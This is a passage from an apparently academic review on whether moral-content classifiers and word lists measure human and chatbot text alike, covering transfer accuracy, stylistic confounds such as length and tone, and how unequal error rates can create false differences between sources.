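CHARM is a more recent classifier based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, trained it on part of the data used for Mformer and on tweets in four languages in which annotators had marked hate speech and the words that justified their moral labels. They compared it with other classifiers, including Mformer, on nine datasets. For each foundation, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate validation set and kept it fixed for the tests.

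The table shows results on eight of the datasets. Both classifiers were trained on texts like those in the first three rows, but not on texts like those in the other five.

| Texts | Mformer AUC | Mformer F1 | CHARM AUC | CHARM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (MFTC) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| News sentences | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
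| Psychologists' descriptions | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Rules about everyday life | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

CHARM's AUC was 0.87 on both tweets and debate arguments, but its F1 fell from 0.72 on the tweets to 0.54 on the arguments. Fu and Rizoiu conclude that the classifier can still rank texts roughly correctly when its fixed thresholds no longer work well.

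A classifier can rank chatbot texts perfectly and still mislabel them. Suppose it gives three caring human texts scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three other human texts scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. Now suppose it scores six chatbot texts half as high, so the caring ones get 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, and the others get 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The caring texts still rank above the others, so the AUC is still 1, but no text reaches 0.5 and the classifier labels none of them as caring. A threshold of 0.25 would fix this, but a researcher would need some labelled chatbot texts to find it.

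F1 can also fall because a moral category is rarer in the new text, even if the threshold is sound. In CHARM's training data, 37% of the tweets expressed loyalty, compared with 8% of the debate arguments. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 on both would have an F1 of about 0.75 on the tweets and 0.39 on the arguments. Changing the threshold would recover little of that loss. Fu and Rizoiu's figures don't show how much of CHARM's decline comes from each cause.

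If the order holds for chatbot text, a researcher can use the scores to pick out the replies from one chatbot that lean most towards care. An estimate of the share of replies that express care is much less trustworthy, because it depends on the threshold. Ordering texts well within each source also isn't enough for comparing sources. In the example, a human text without care scored 0.4, as high as the most caring chatbot text.

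The order doesn't always hold either. CHARM's AUC was 0.91 on Reddit comments but 0.73 on the rules about chatbot replies. When Fu and Rizoiu left the Reddit comments out of the training data, the average AUC over all nine datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.63, and the AUC on the psychologists' descriptions fell from 0.89 to 0.53, close to chance. The AUC on the MFTC also fell, from 0.87 to 0.66, although tweets from that corpus were still in the training data, so a lack of similar examples can't be the whole explanation.

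Fu and Rizoiu later used CHARM to study moral language and retweets during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they tested it on some of the tweets they wanted to score. Three people labelled 100 tweets without seeing CHARM's scores, and its AUC against their majority labels was 0.84. Fu and Rizoiu acknowledge that 100 tweets are too few to show much about its accuracy on the rarer foundations.

### An emotion classifier on model-written tweets

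The largest drop in accuracy between human and model-written text comes from a study of emotion. For *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, write English tweets expressing ten emotions. Each model produced 1,000 tweets per emotion between December 2024 and March 2025. Alsadhan trained BERT on human texts, on the models' tweets or on both, and tested each version on both kinds of text. A second experiment did the same for five personality traits in Arabic texts, using a version of BERT made for Arabic.

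| Training texts | Test texts | F1 for emotion | F1 for personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Human | Model-written | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Model-written | Human | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Model-written | Model-written | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Both | Human | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both | Model-written | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The emotion classifier trained on human texts fell from an F1 of 0.77 to 0.18 on the models' tweets. Random guessing among ten equally common emotions would give about 0.10. Scores also varied widely by emotion. On Gemini's tweets, the classifier scored 0.66 for disgust and 0.54 for irony but averaged 0.18 over all ten emotions, so its average for the other eight must have been below 0.08.

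If moral classifiers behaved like this, scores for chatbot text would be nearly worthless. There are several reasons not to draw that conclusion yet.

Emotion is a different concept from moral content, and classifiers for one may transfer better than classifiers for the other. The labels on the models' tweets also came from the prompts, not from readers' judgments. If Alsadhan asked a model for a tweet expressing trust and it produced one that most people would call joyful, a classifier that labelled the tweet "joy" would be marked wrong. The F1 of 0.77 for training and testing on model-written tweets shows that the models wrote differently for different emotions, but not that people would recognise the intended emotions.

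Alsadhan also told the models in the prompt not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms, so that the classifiers couldn't just spot keywords. But people who tweet about anger can write "I'm so angry", and a classifier trained on their tweets will learn to rely on such words. The instructions kept those words out of the models' tweets and so caused part of the shift in wording. Ordinary chatbot replies have no such restriction and often name a feeling outright ("That sounds frustrating").

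Alsadhan combined four datasets of human text, including one for irony and another for sarcasm. A classifier could learn to recognise which dataset a text came from and use that as a clue to the emotion. The clue would raise its score on held-back human texts but fail on text from any new source, whether human or machine. The labels listed for the four datasets don't include disgust, trust or anticipation, so readers can't tell where the human examples of those three emotions came from.

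Without a test on a fifth human dataset, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the change from human to model authors. Scores can also be low when people wrote both the training and test data. In Guo and colleagues' moral results, which use a slightly different measure of F1, BERT scored only 0.10 on the congressional tweets after training on the pandemic tweets. An F1 of 0.18 on model-written text therefore does not prove that such text is harder to score than text from an unfamiliar human source.

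A classifier trained on both human texts and the models' tweets scored 0.71 on the human texts and 0.73 on the tweets. Alsadhan describes the added tweets as noise, because both scores are slightly lower than those of classifiers trained and tested on a single source. But joint training is well worthwhile for someone who needs to score both sources, since it raises the score on model-written text from 0.18 to 0.73 and lowers the score on human text by only 0.06.

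A separate classifier in the study could tell human from model-written English texts with an F1 of 0.97, so the joint classifier could have learned a different set of rules for each source. Its performance on both therefore doesn't show that the same words signal the same emotions in human and model-written text.

In the personality experiment, accuracy did not drop in the same way. The classifier trained on human texts did slightly better on model-written texts (0.54) than on human ones (0.45). Its accuracy on human texts was already poor, probably in part because it was trained on only 1,335 of them, so it had less accuracy to lose. The models may also have written more obvious versions of each trait than real people do, which would fit the score of 0.83 when a classifier was trained and tested on model-written texts. The result shows that a large drop isn't inevitable, but the language,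 the task and the amount of data all differed from the emotion experiment, so it's unclear which of them prevented one.

### A fiction classifier on model-written stories

Another classifier trained on human writing mostly kept its accuracy on model-written text. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) studied how stories describe their settings. Its classifiers, one for English and one for German, sort sentences into five categories: "action space" (characters move around or handle objects), "perceived space" (the setting creates a mood), places that a character looks at, neutral description, and "no space" (no setting).

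The researchers trained the classifiers on human fiction. They then had four language models continue the opening sentences of older novels and stories, and two people labelled 600 sentences from the continuations. The annotators initially agreed on 79% of the sentences and settled the rest by discussion. The classifiers matched the final labels on 78%.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German |
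|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The average F1 on GPT 4.1's sentences was 0.81 in English and 0.855 in German, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 on human fiction, so performance did not drop sharply as it did in the emotion study.

Mistral 3.2 was the exception. It sometimes wrote garbled sentences that mentioned places without making sense, especially in German. The annotators labelled these "no space", but the classifier usually assigned them a setting because the human fiction it was trained on contained no such sentences. Checking only GPT 4.1 would have missed the problem. Newer models may rarely write garbled German, but their text could have other features that are missing from the training data.

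Each figure in the table comes from only 75 sentences, so a measured accuracy of 77% could plausibly reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 85%. Mistral's German result is clearly lower than the other German ones, but most of the remaining differences could be due to chance.

The published precision and recall figures also imply that the sample contained 120 sentences for each category the classifiers had assigned, so the 78% isn't the accuracy on a typical page. The classifiers were correct on 93% of the sentences they labeled "no space" but only 71% of those they labeled "perceived space". If most sentences in the stories have no setting, accuracy on a whole story would be higher than 78%. For a researcher interested in mood, the 71% matters more, and it is lower than the 81% and 86% on human fiction in English and German.

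### Why the two results might differ

The fiction study compared the classifiers' labels with readers' labels, while the emotion study compared its classifier's labels with the prompts. This alone could explain much of the difference in their results. If Alsadhan had asked people to label the models' tweets, the classifier might have matched their labels far more than 18% of the time, or people might have sorted the tweets no more accurately than the classifier did.

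The texts also differed. Each story began with a real sentence from a novel and followed its genre, which strongly encouraged output similar to the training data. The emotion prompts asked for everyday tweets without the most obvious words. Chatbot advice falls somewhere in between, because the chatbot can mention harm or fairness but doesn't start from a human tweet and continue in the same style.

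Accuracy may also depend on the category being classified. In a sentence about a man dragging a chair across a room, ordinary nouns and verbs show the setting, but emotions and moral concerns often depend on what a reader infers. In the fiction study, annotators agreed least about perceived space, which requires a judgment about mood, and the classifiers' labels were also least often correct for that category. This is only one category in one study, but it suggests that a classifier for moral concerns could lose more accuracy on model-written text than one for physical settings.

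### What a direct test would require

A direct test would apply a moral classifier trained on human writing to chatbot replies that people had labelled for the moral concerns they express. None of the classifier studies described above did this. Nguyen and colleagues used human-written rules about chatbot replies, as did Fu and Rizoiu.

Liu and colleagues came closer to answering this question because they tested their classifier on some model-written text. Each situation they took from the MIC consists of a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply. But they had also trained the classifier on such pairs, so the test can't show how a classifier trained only on human writing would do.

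The labels in that corpus also measure something slightly different from the moral content of a reply. They give the foundation behind a rule that a person applied to the reply, and the reply may follow the rule or break it. If a chatbot casually recommended hitting a dog, someone might write a rule against cruelty and label the rule as care, although the reply expresses no concern for the dog. A classifier that correctly found no care in the reply would then be scored as wrong.

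The closest evidence on moral classifiers and model-edited text comes from Sourati and colleagues, who found that classifiers of writers' moral values lost some accuracy on AI rewrites. F1 fell much less than it did for emotion, but the rewrites kept most of what people had originally written, so the result may not hold for text that a chatbot writes from scratch.

The evidence therefore doesn't support any standard correction, such as taking 10% off a classifier's published F1. The published F1 isn't a reliable upper limit either, because Alsadhan's personality classifier did better on model-written text than on the human texts it was built for.

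## Which features of model prose can change a moral score?

A chatbot's reply to a woman whose husband monitors her phone could get a higher care score than a person's reply just because it is longer. A stylistic confound is a feature of prose that changes a score without a matching change in moral content. Other likely confounds include vocabulary, tone, formality and habits such as repeating the user's words, and their effects differ between instruments.

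### Length

Suppose 2% of the words in online advice match a lexicon's entries for care, and that each word's chance of matching is independent of the others. A text of n words then contains at least one match with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If 2% of the words in both short and long replies are care words, and these occur independently, the chance that a reply contains at least one is about 40% for a reply of 25 words and 98% for a reply of 200 words. A researcher who records only whether a reply contains a care word will therefore find care in nearly all the long replies and in fewer than half of the short ones. In real texts, moral words tend to cluster, which lowers these probabilities, but the probabilities still rise with length.

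The researcher could instead count the matches, or divide the count by the number of words. The three rules can give three different verdicts on the same pair of texts:

| Scoring rule | Person's reply (25 words, 1 match) | Chatbot's reply (200 words, 4 matches) | Higher care score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 4 | Chatbot |
| Rate | 4% | 2% | Person |
| Presence | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The count measures how much care vocabulary the woman would read in total, and the rate measures how concentrated it is. Both rules are legitimate, but the claim that chatbots "use more care language" is ambiguous until the researcher says which one produced it.

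eMFD scores are averages over the matching words, so they vary less in longer replies but aren't systematically higher or lower. A short reply with only one match can score very high or very low, while a long reply with twenty matches will usually score close to the average. If a researcher selects the highest-scoring replies for closer study, many of them will probably be short.

Classifiers have a similar problem when researchers split long replies into sentences. A classifier might wrongly detect care in 5% of sentences that express none, and researchers might count a reply as expressing care if the classifier flags any sentence in it. If the errors are independent, a two-sentence reply that expresses no care has a 10% chance of being misclassified, and a 15-sentence reply has a 54% chance.

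Models often write more than people in response to the same request. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave 240 people and four ChatGPT models an essay question that asked for at least 250 words. The people were grouped by education and first language, and the group averages ranged from 266 to 287 words. The models' averages ranged from 350 words (GPT-4.5) to 543 (GPT-4). If 2% of the words in each essay were care words, people would use five or six per essay and GPT-4 would use eleven.

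Model text can also be shorter than human text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human-written abstracts of research papers averaged 189 tokens, model-written ones 175 and model-rewritten ones 143.

### Vocabulary

Word-list scores also depend on how varied a text's vocabulary is. A reply that uses "harm" five times gets the same MFD score as one of equal length that uses five different care words. Repetition can therefore inflate a score, while a varied vocabulary can lower it because rare synonyms are less likely to be on the list.

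Linguists have often measured lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, and their results conflict. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies and found near-unanimous reports, with two exceptions, that model-written text is less lexically diverse than human text. However, 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5.

Kendro and colleagues found the opposite. In an average stretch of 50 words, people used 38 or 39 different words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 41 or 42, and GPT-4.5 and o4-mini used 44 or 45. The newer models differed most from people, but even GPT-3.5 used a more varied vocabulary than people did, so the age of the models can't fully explain why the findings conflict.

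Part of the explanation may be how researchers measure diversity. A common measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because writers start to repeat words. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) used this ratio to compare human and model comments on 13,498 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Comments from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had lower ratios than the human comments. In one example, a person's comment has a ratio of 0.81 and GPT-3.5's has 0.49, but the person's comment is also shorter. The models also scored lower on a measure that is less sensitive to length, so length may not account for the whole gap.

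Lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar, affects any score that divides by the total number of words. Suppose a person and a chatbot each write a reply in which 6% of the content words are care words, but content words make up 50% of the person's reply and 60% of the chatbot's. Care words then make up 3% of all words in the person's reply and 3.6% in the chatbot's. If the researcher removes grammatical words such as "the" and "of" before scoring, both rates become 6%.

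The evidence on density is also mixed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that human scientific texts contain more grammatical words than texts written with a model's help, which suggests that model-assisted prose is denser. Earlier studies cited in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found fewer content words in model-written text. Researchers therefore have to measure density in the texts they score.

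### Tone and formality

Positive tone most directly affects instruments that use sentiment to separate virtue from vice, such as the eMFD. It could also affect DDR, because its seed words for care can include "kindness" and "compassion", and a friendly reply may have a vector close to theirs whatever the reply advises.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* uses a related method called FrameAxis. For each foundation, the method defines an axis in the embedding space that runs from vice words to virtue words. It then calculates an intensity score from the similarity between this axis and the words in a response. Ordinary words such as "wonderful" or "unfortunately" also affect the score. The lower care and fairness scores of xAI's models could therefore partly reflect a blunter style.

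The difference in tone between model and human writing varies. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found that studies consistently report model-written text to be more neutral, but disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. One study they reviewed found less fear and anger in model-written news, and another found that model-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

Newer models can add both positive and negative emotion to text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. General revisions raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. A score that subtracts negative words from positive ones could miss much of this change.

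Formal prose can raise a word-list score by replacing concrete descriptions with abstract nouns. A friend might tell the woman, "Get out before he hits you." A chatbot might write, "Please prioritise your safety and protection." The MFD counts two care words in the chatbot's sentence and none in the friend's, though most readers would find at least as much concern in the friend's. Formal words can also match the list by accident, as "legal" and "position" did when the MFD was used to score German manifestos for authority.

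Terčon and Dobrovoljc found that model-written text is generally more formal and impersonal, with more nouns and fewer first-person pronouns. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar shift, with 40% to 60% fewer pronouns in the general revisions. But they also found 57% to 90% more adjectives, while Terčon and Dobrovoljc's review reports fewer. The models and tasks differ, and either could explain the disagreement.

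For a classifier, the effect of formality is harder to predict, because it depends on the prose in the training data.

### Moral words without moral concern

Some chatbot habits add moral words to a reply without adding a moral concern. These habits affect scores from word lists the most, because word lists ignore context.

Chatbots tend to repeat the user's wording, which can change a moral score. The woman might ask, "Am I betraying him if I tell my sister?" If a chatbot answers, "Telling your sister isn't betraying him," the reply gets a loyalty match because it repeats her word "betraying". Dönmez and colleagues found that models' comments resembled the original posts in style more than people's comments did. For explicit respect towards others, the correlation with the post was 0.72 for models and 0.47 for people. They measured general features, not repeated words, but a researcher could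 check for repetition by removing the prompt's moral words from each reply and rescoring it.

Refusals and disclaimers also contain moral vocabulary. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with requests that could harm someone" has twelve words, and "harm" alone gives it a care rate of 8%. A helpful 200-word answer with four care words has a rate of 2%. A model that refuses often could therefore score higher on care than one that gives useful advice. If the model uses the same sentence for every refusal, the score mostly measures how often it refuses, although some refusals express concern for a possible victim.

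A reply that lists both sides' views can match several moral foundations without endorsing any of them. For example, "Supporters say the law protects children, while critics say it undermines parents' authority" contains words for care and authority. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged essays to be neutral 69% more often when their writers relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini than when they wrote without a model. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. A balanced summary should count if the researcher wants to measure the considerations a text mentions, but not if they want to measure only the ones it supports.

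The MFD also counts denials of harm. "There is nothing harmful here" gets a care match, and so does "harmless", because the MFD uses the stem "harm\*". A human coder might reasonably say that denying harm still treats it as morally relevant. But if the score is meant to measure concern for the woman, "Your husband's behaviour is harmless" should score lower than "Your husband's behaviour is harmful". A classifier that uses context can learn this distinction if its training data includes enough negated examples.

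### Moral language in persuasive arguments

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, found that a model's arguments were more complex than people's and contained more moral language. He used texts from an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each of 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, Anthropic had three people each write an argument of about 250 words. Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments of the same target length using four prompts, which asked for a compelling case, expert rhetoric, logical reasoning or a deceptive argument that could use invented facts. Readers found the model's arguments about as persuasive as people's.

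Carrasco-Farré analysed 672 entries for Claude and 522 for people, with these averages:

| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Virtue words | 8.66 | 7.32 |
| Vice words | 3.43 | 2.60 |
| US school grade needed to read the text | 13.26 | 12.16 |
| Perplexity (a measure of vocabulary) | 111.39 | 102.69 |
| Net sentiment | 1.00 | 0.98 |

All the differences except the one in sentiment were statistically significant. The t-tests comparing the averages did not adjust for length or complexity.

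The moral score is a count, and Carrasco-Farré doesn't report how long the arguments were. If Claude's averaged 250 words and people's averaged 205, both would have used moral words at a rate of about 4.8%, and length would explain the entire difference. A shared target of 250 words doesn't rule this out, since people and models in Kendro and colleagues' study wrote essays of very different lengths in response to the same question. Anthropic has released the arguments, so other researchers could calculate the rates.

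The perplexity result may also reflect length. Carrasco-Farré calculates it as

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the text made up by the word x. If all n words in a text are different, its perplexity is n, so longer texts tend to score higher. The type-token ratio moves in the opposite direction. If models simply wrote more than people, Carrasco-Farré could find their vocabulary more complex while Dönmez and colleagues found it less diverse.

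Difficult prose is a less likely explanation for the moral result. With the prompt for expert rhetoric, Claude's arguments were no harder to read than people's, but they still contained significantly more moral words. Positive tone doesn't explain it well either, because the net sentiment scores were almost identical. However, Claude's arguments could contain both more positive and more negative words, which would cancel out in the net score.

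The individual words suggest that register affected the scores. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in Claude's entries and 9 times in people's, and "dignity" appeared 60 times in Claude's and 9 times in people's. People used "love", "bullying" and "racism" more often than Claude did. An account of children bullying a classmate may express as much concern about harm as an appeal to dignity does, but it could easily contain fewer words from a moral lexicon.

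The result is harder to interpret because Carrasco-Farré names the eMFD as his dictionary but reports word counts in ten virtue and vice categories, while the eMFD's usual output is an average weight. He may have used a different list or adapted the scoring.

He also seems to have counted every argument three times. Anthropic had three readers rate each one, and every word count he lists is a multiple of three. This wouldn't change the averages, but it would make them look too precise. Correcting for it would widen the 95% confidence interval for the difference in moral words from 1.44–2.92 to about 0.9–3.5. That is still clearly above zero, but the 0.45 difference in words for the care virtue would no longer be significant.

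A later study suggests that length doesn't fully explain such differences. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared fundraising posts for cancer charities written by GPT-4.5 and by people, with a limit of 280 characters. The posts were similar in length, and GPT-4.5's averaged about 36 words. GPT-4.5 still used more moral language, measured as a share of words by the word-counting program LIWC. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.09 in the other.

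GPT-4.5's posts were also more positive and harder to read, so the difference in moral scores could still come from tone or register. Readers rated the posts as more persuasive and gave slightly more money in response, but the researchers did not ask readers which moral concerns the posts expressed.

Dönmez and colleagues found large differences in style between human and AI comments, although they did not use a moral lexicon. The AI comments were more explicitly respectful, contained less negative emotion and used more words associated with trust. A simple statistical model could tell the two groups apart with about 99% accuracy from features of this kind. Automatic tools scored most of these features, so a high score for respect doesn't prove that readers would find the comment respectful.

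### When style is part of the moral content

Some differences in style may be part of how a text expresses moral concern, so removing all of them before comparing moral scores could also remove moral content. A warm tone can be part of caring for the woman, and a respectful opening can be part of treating her fairly. Claude's use of "dignity" may be a habit of formal prose or a real appeal to dignity.

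If a chatbot expresses more care than people do by using warmer language, adjusting for style can remove the difference the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who compares only equally warm replies will mostly be comparing the chatbot's coldest replies with people's warmest ones, and could find no difference in care even though readers would find a large one between typical replies. Dividing by length can have a similar effect. If the chatbot writes a woman four sentences of concern because it also considers her money, children and isolation, the resulting rate won't reflect that it covered more.

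This objection is strong for warmth and respect, but weak for the number of grammatical words or list formatting. Researchers can reasonably adjust for features that could change without changing the moral concerns a reader perceives. For tone, it is better to report results with and without the adjustment, because the two comparisons measure different things. Asking readers whether a feature changes the moral concerns they perceive helps, but style can influence their judgments too.

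Statistical adjustment also needs human and model texts with similar styles. If a simple classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly, as in Dönmez and colleagues' data, there may be very few comparable pairs. The adjusted result then depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about kinds of text that are missing from the data.

### Tests that separate style from moral content

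Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by changing the texts. The simplest change is to match their length. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, did this by including the length of each human text in the prompt for its model-written counterpart. They also removed headings, bullet points, notes about how the model had written the text, and stock openings such as "Certainly!". They were studying AI-text detectors, but the same cleaning would help with moral scores.

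Models don't always follow length instructions, so researchers should check the length of the texts. They can score several equally long passages from each text and average the scores, as Kendro and colleagues did for lexical diversity, rather than cut longer texts down.

Researchers can test whether style alone changes a moral score by rewriting a person's reply in a chatbot's style, or a chatbot's reply in a person's style, while keeping the moral content the same. If the score changes, the instrument is responding to style.

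It is hard to keep the content the same when a model edits a text. One student in Abdulhai and colleagues' data wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. Even when asked for minimal edits, the three models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

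*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) found that giving Llama 3 different personas in the prompt also substantially changed its persuasive language, even when the task was only to paraphrase. Researchers should therefore check machine paraphrases before treating them as equivalent to the originals.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this general kind. In a survey, 39 participants rated how wrong the actions were in established moral vignettes and in new ones by GPT-5-mini. On a five-point scale, the established vignettes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31. The similar averages are reassuring, but they don't prove that each new vignette expresses the intended concern, because a story about betrayal and one about cruelty could seem equally wrong.

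Matched edits change the moral content and keep the style fixed, which is the reverse of paraphrase. Changing "harmful" to "harmless" in a sentence about the husband's behaviour removes the concern for the woman but leaves the sentence's length, structure and formality the same. The MFD would fail this test because it would give both versions the same care score.

Researchers can combine paraphrases and matched edits by writing four versions of a reply. These care scores are invented:

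| | No concern for her safety | Concern for her safety |
|---|---|---|
| Person's style | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot's style | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Here the chatbot's style adds 0.20 whether or not the reply expresses concern, and concern adds 0.40 in either style. In the earlier linear model of measurement invariance, this style effect is a difference in the baseline α. If the chatbot's scores were instead 0.30 and 0.40, concern would add only 0.10 in the chatbot's style, a quarter of what it adds in the human style, and this would be a difference in λ.

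Greco and colleagues came close to a matched edit when they told models to strengthen or weaken a moral foundation, but they let the models change the style too. A proper test would need many sets of four versions, and readers would need to confirm that the moral content changed only where it should.

The results would apply mainly to the models and prompts tested. Xia and colleagues compared seven models, six prompting methods and four kinds of text, and found no single linguistic feature that explained detectors' performance in every setting. Only nine of the 44 studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed used more than one prompt, so even well-replicated style differences may depend on the prompt.

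## When do measurement errors create a false difference between human and model text?

If a classifier's error rates differ between human and model-written text, it can produce a large difference where none exists. Researchers often defend an imperfect instrument by pointing out that they used it on both sources. Their argument is that if a classifier misses a fifth of the caring replies from people and a fifth of those from a chatbot, its mistakes will cancel out, or at worst make a real difference look smaller. He and colleagues defended their comparison of tweets in this way.

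### When errors only shrink a difference

Suppose that a share p of the texts in a collection express care. The share that a classifier flags is then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the caring texts that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for model text (m) and human text (h), subtracting the human equation from the model one gives

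q_m − q_h = (p_m − p_h) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the last factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags texts at random. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, J is 0.70. If 50% of a chatbot's replies and 30% of human replies express care, the classifier flags 45% and 31%, so it measures a true gap of 20 points as 14. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction when J is between 0 and 1, and it reverses when J is negative.

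This result applies only to a simple comparison of two shares. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call it a widespread misconception that misclassification always pushes results towards zero. In a regression with several explanatory variables, or in a non-linear model such as logistic regression, even random mistakes can exaggerate an effect.

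### The argument in a study of fiction

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the cancellation argument explicitly and support it with more checks than most studies do. They studied emotion in fiction, not moral content. They cut off 3,353 human stories at four points and had four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, write the rest. One was the base version, trained only to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

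A classifier gave each sentence one emotion label. The main measure, "affective charge", is the share of sentences labelled as conflict or as surprise and curiosity. For stories from *The New Yorker*, affective charge was 41.0% in the human endings and 20.7% in the endings by the final version of the model. Li and colleagues argue that the classifier's error "can only push the two sources toward each other", because they used the same classifier on both.

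When they replaced the single labels with the classifier's probabilities, the shares were 41.1% and 24.2%, so forcing each sentence into one category doesn't explain the gap. In a simulation, the classifier's measured error rates shrank a true gap of about 20 points to 10.3. Correcting the observed gap for the same error rates enlarged it from 20.3 points to 41.3, and the smaller gaps in two other story collections also grew. The results also held after they adjusted for the number of sentences in each ending.

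The simulation and the correction both apply the same error rates to human and model text. Those rates come from 1,000 sentences of literary prose, none of them from the study's model-written endings. Both checks therefore show what happens if the error rates are equal, without testing whether they are. The rates may not apply even to the human stories. By a rough calculation from the published precision and recall, the rates imply that more than half of the sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings are charged, compared with 30% of the test sentences.

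The adjustment for length also doesn't account for sentence length. The base version averaged about 41 words per sentence on the *New Yorker* stories, while people averaged 16. A longer sentence is more likely to contain something emotional, which may partly explain why the base version's affective charge was 79%. Sentence length can't explain the main result, because the final version's sentences averaged 15 words.

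The direction of the main result is probably right. Suppose that 45% of the sentences were charged in both sources and that specificity was 0.90 for both. The classifier would then produce the observed shares only if its sensitivity fell from 0.79 on human text to 0.34 on model text, which is possible but would be a very large drop. The size of the gap is much less certain, and Li and colleagues advise caution about it because their instruments may be biased.

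### When errors create a difference

A chatbot's stock sympathy could make its caring replies easier to detect and also cause more false alarms. In this invented example, care is equally common in both sources:

| | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that express care | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correctly flagged | 24% | 28.5% |
| Wrongly flagged | 7% | 14% |
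| Total flagged | 31% | 42.5% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The researcher would report that care is 11.5 points more common in model text. When the true shares are equal, the size of the false gap is

p × (sensitivity_m − sensitivity_h) + (1 − p) × (specificity_h − specificity_m)

which here is 0.045 + 0.07. The false alarms contribute more, because 70% of the texts express no care and every one of them is a chance for a false alarm.

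A larger sample doesn't remove the false difference. With 10,000 texts from each source, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10.2 to 12.8 points, so the researcher would be very confident of a difference that doesn't exist. Checking the classifier on both sources doesn't reveal the problem if the researcher reports only F1, which is 0.79 for both. Studies that compare sources need to report sensitivity and specificity for each source.

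Unequal errors can also hide or reverse a real difference. If only about 15% of the model texts expressed care, half the human share, the classifier would flag 31% of the model texts and the researcher would find no gap. If 20% did, it would flag 35%, and the model would appear to express more care than people when it expressed less.

A widely used classifier has produced a false finding of this kind on human writing. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that rates how toxic a comment is, on 448,000 comments from news sites. It was 92% accurate, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic if they mentioned race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels, comments with more likes seemed slightly less toxic, but they found no such relationship when they used human labels.

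The same judge can also have different error rates on text from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether other models' answers to exam questions were correct. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its J was 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5. In maths the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance. Correctness is much more clear-cut than care, so these figures don't show how far a moral classifier's error rates would differ.

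### One model, two prompts

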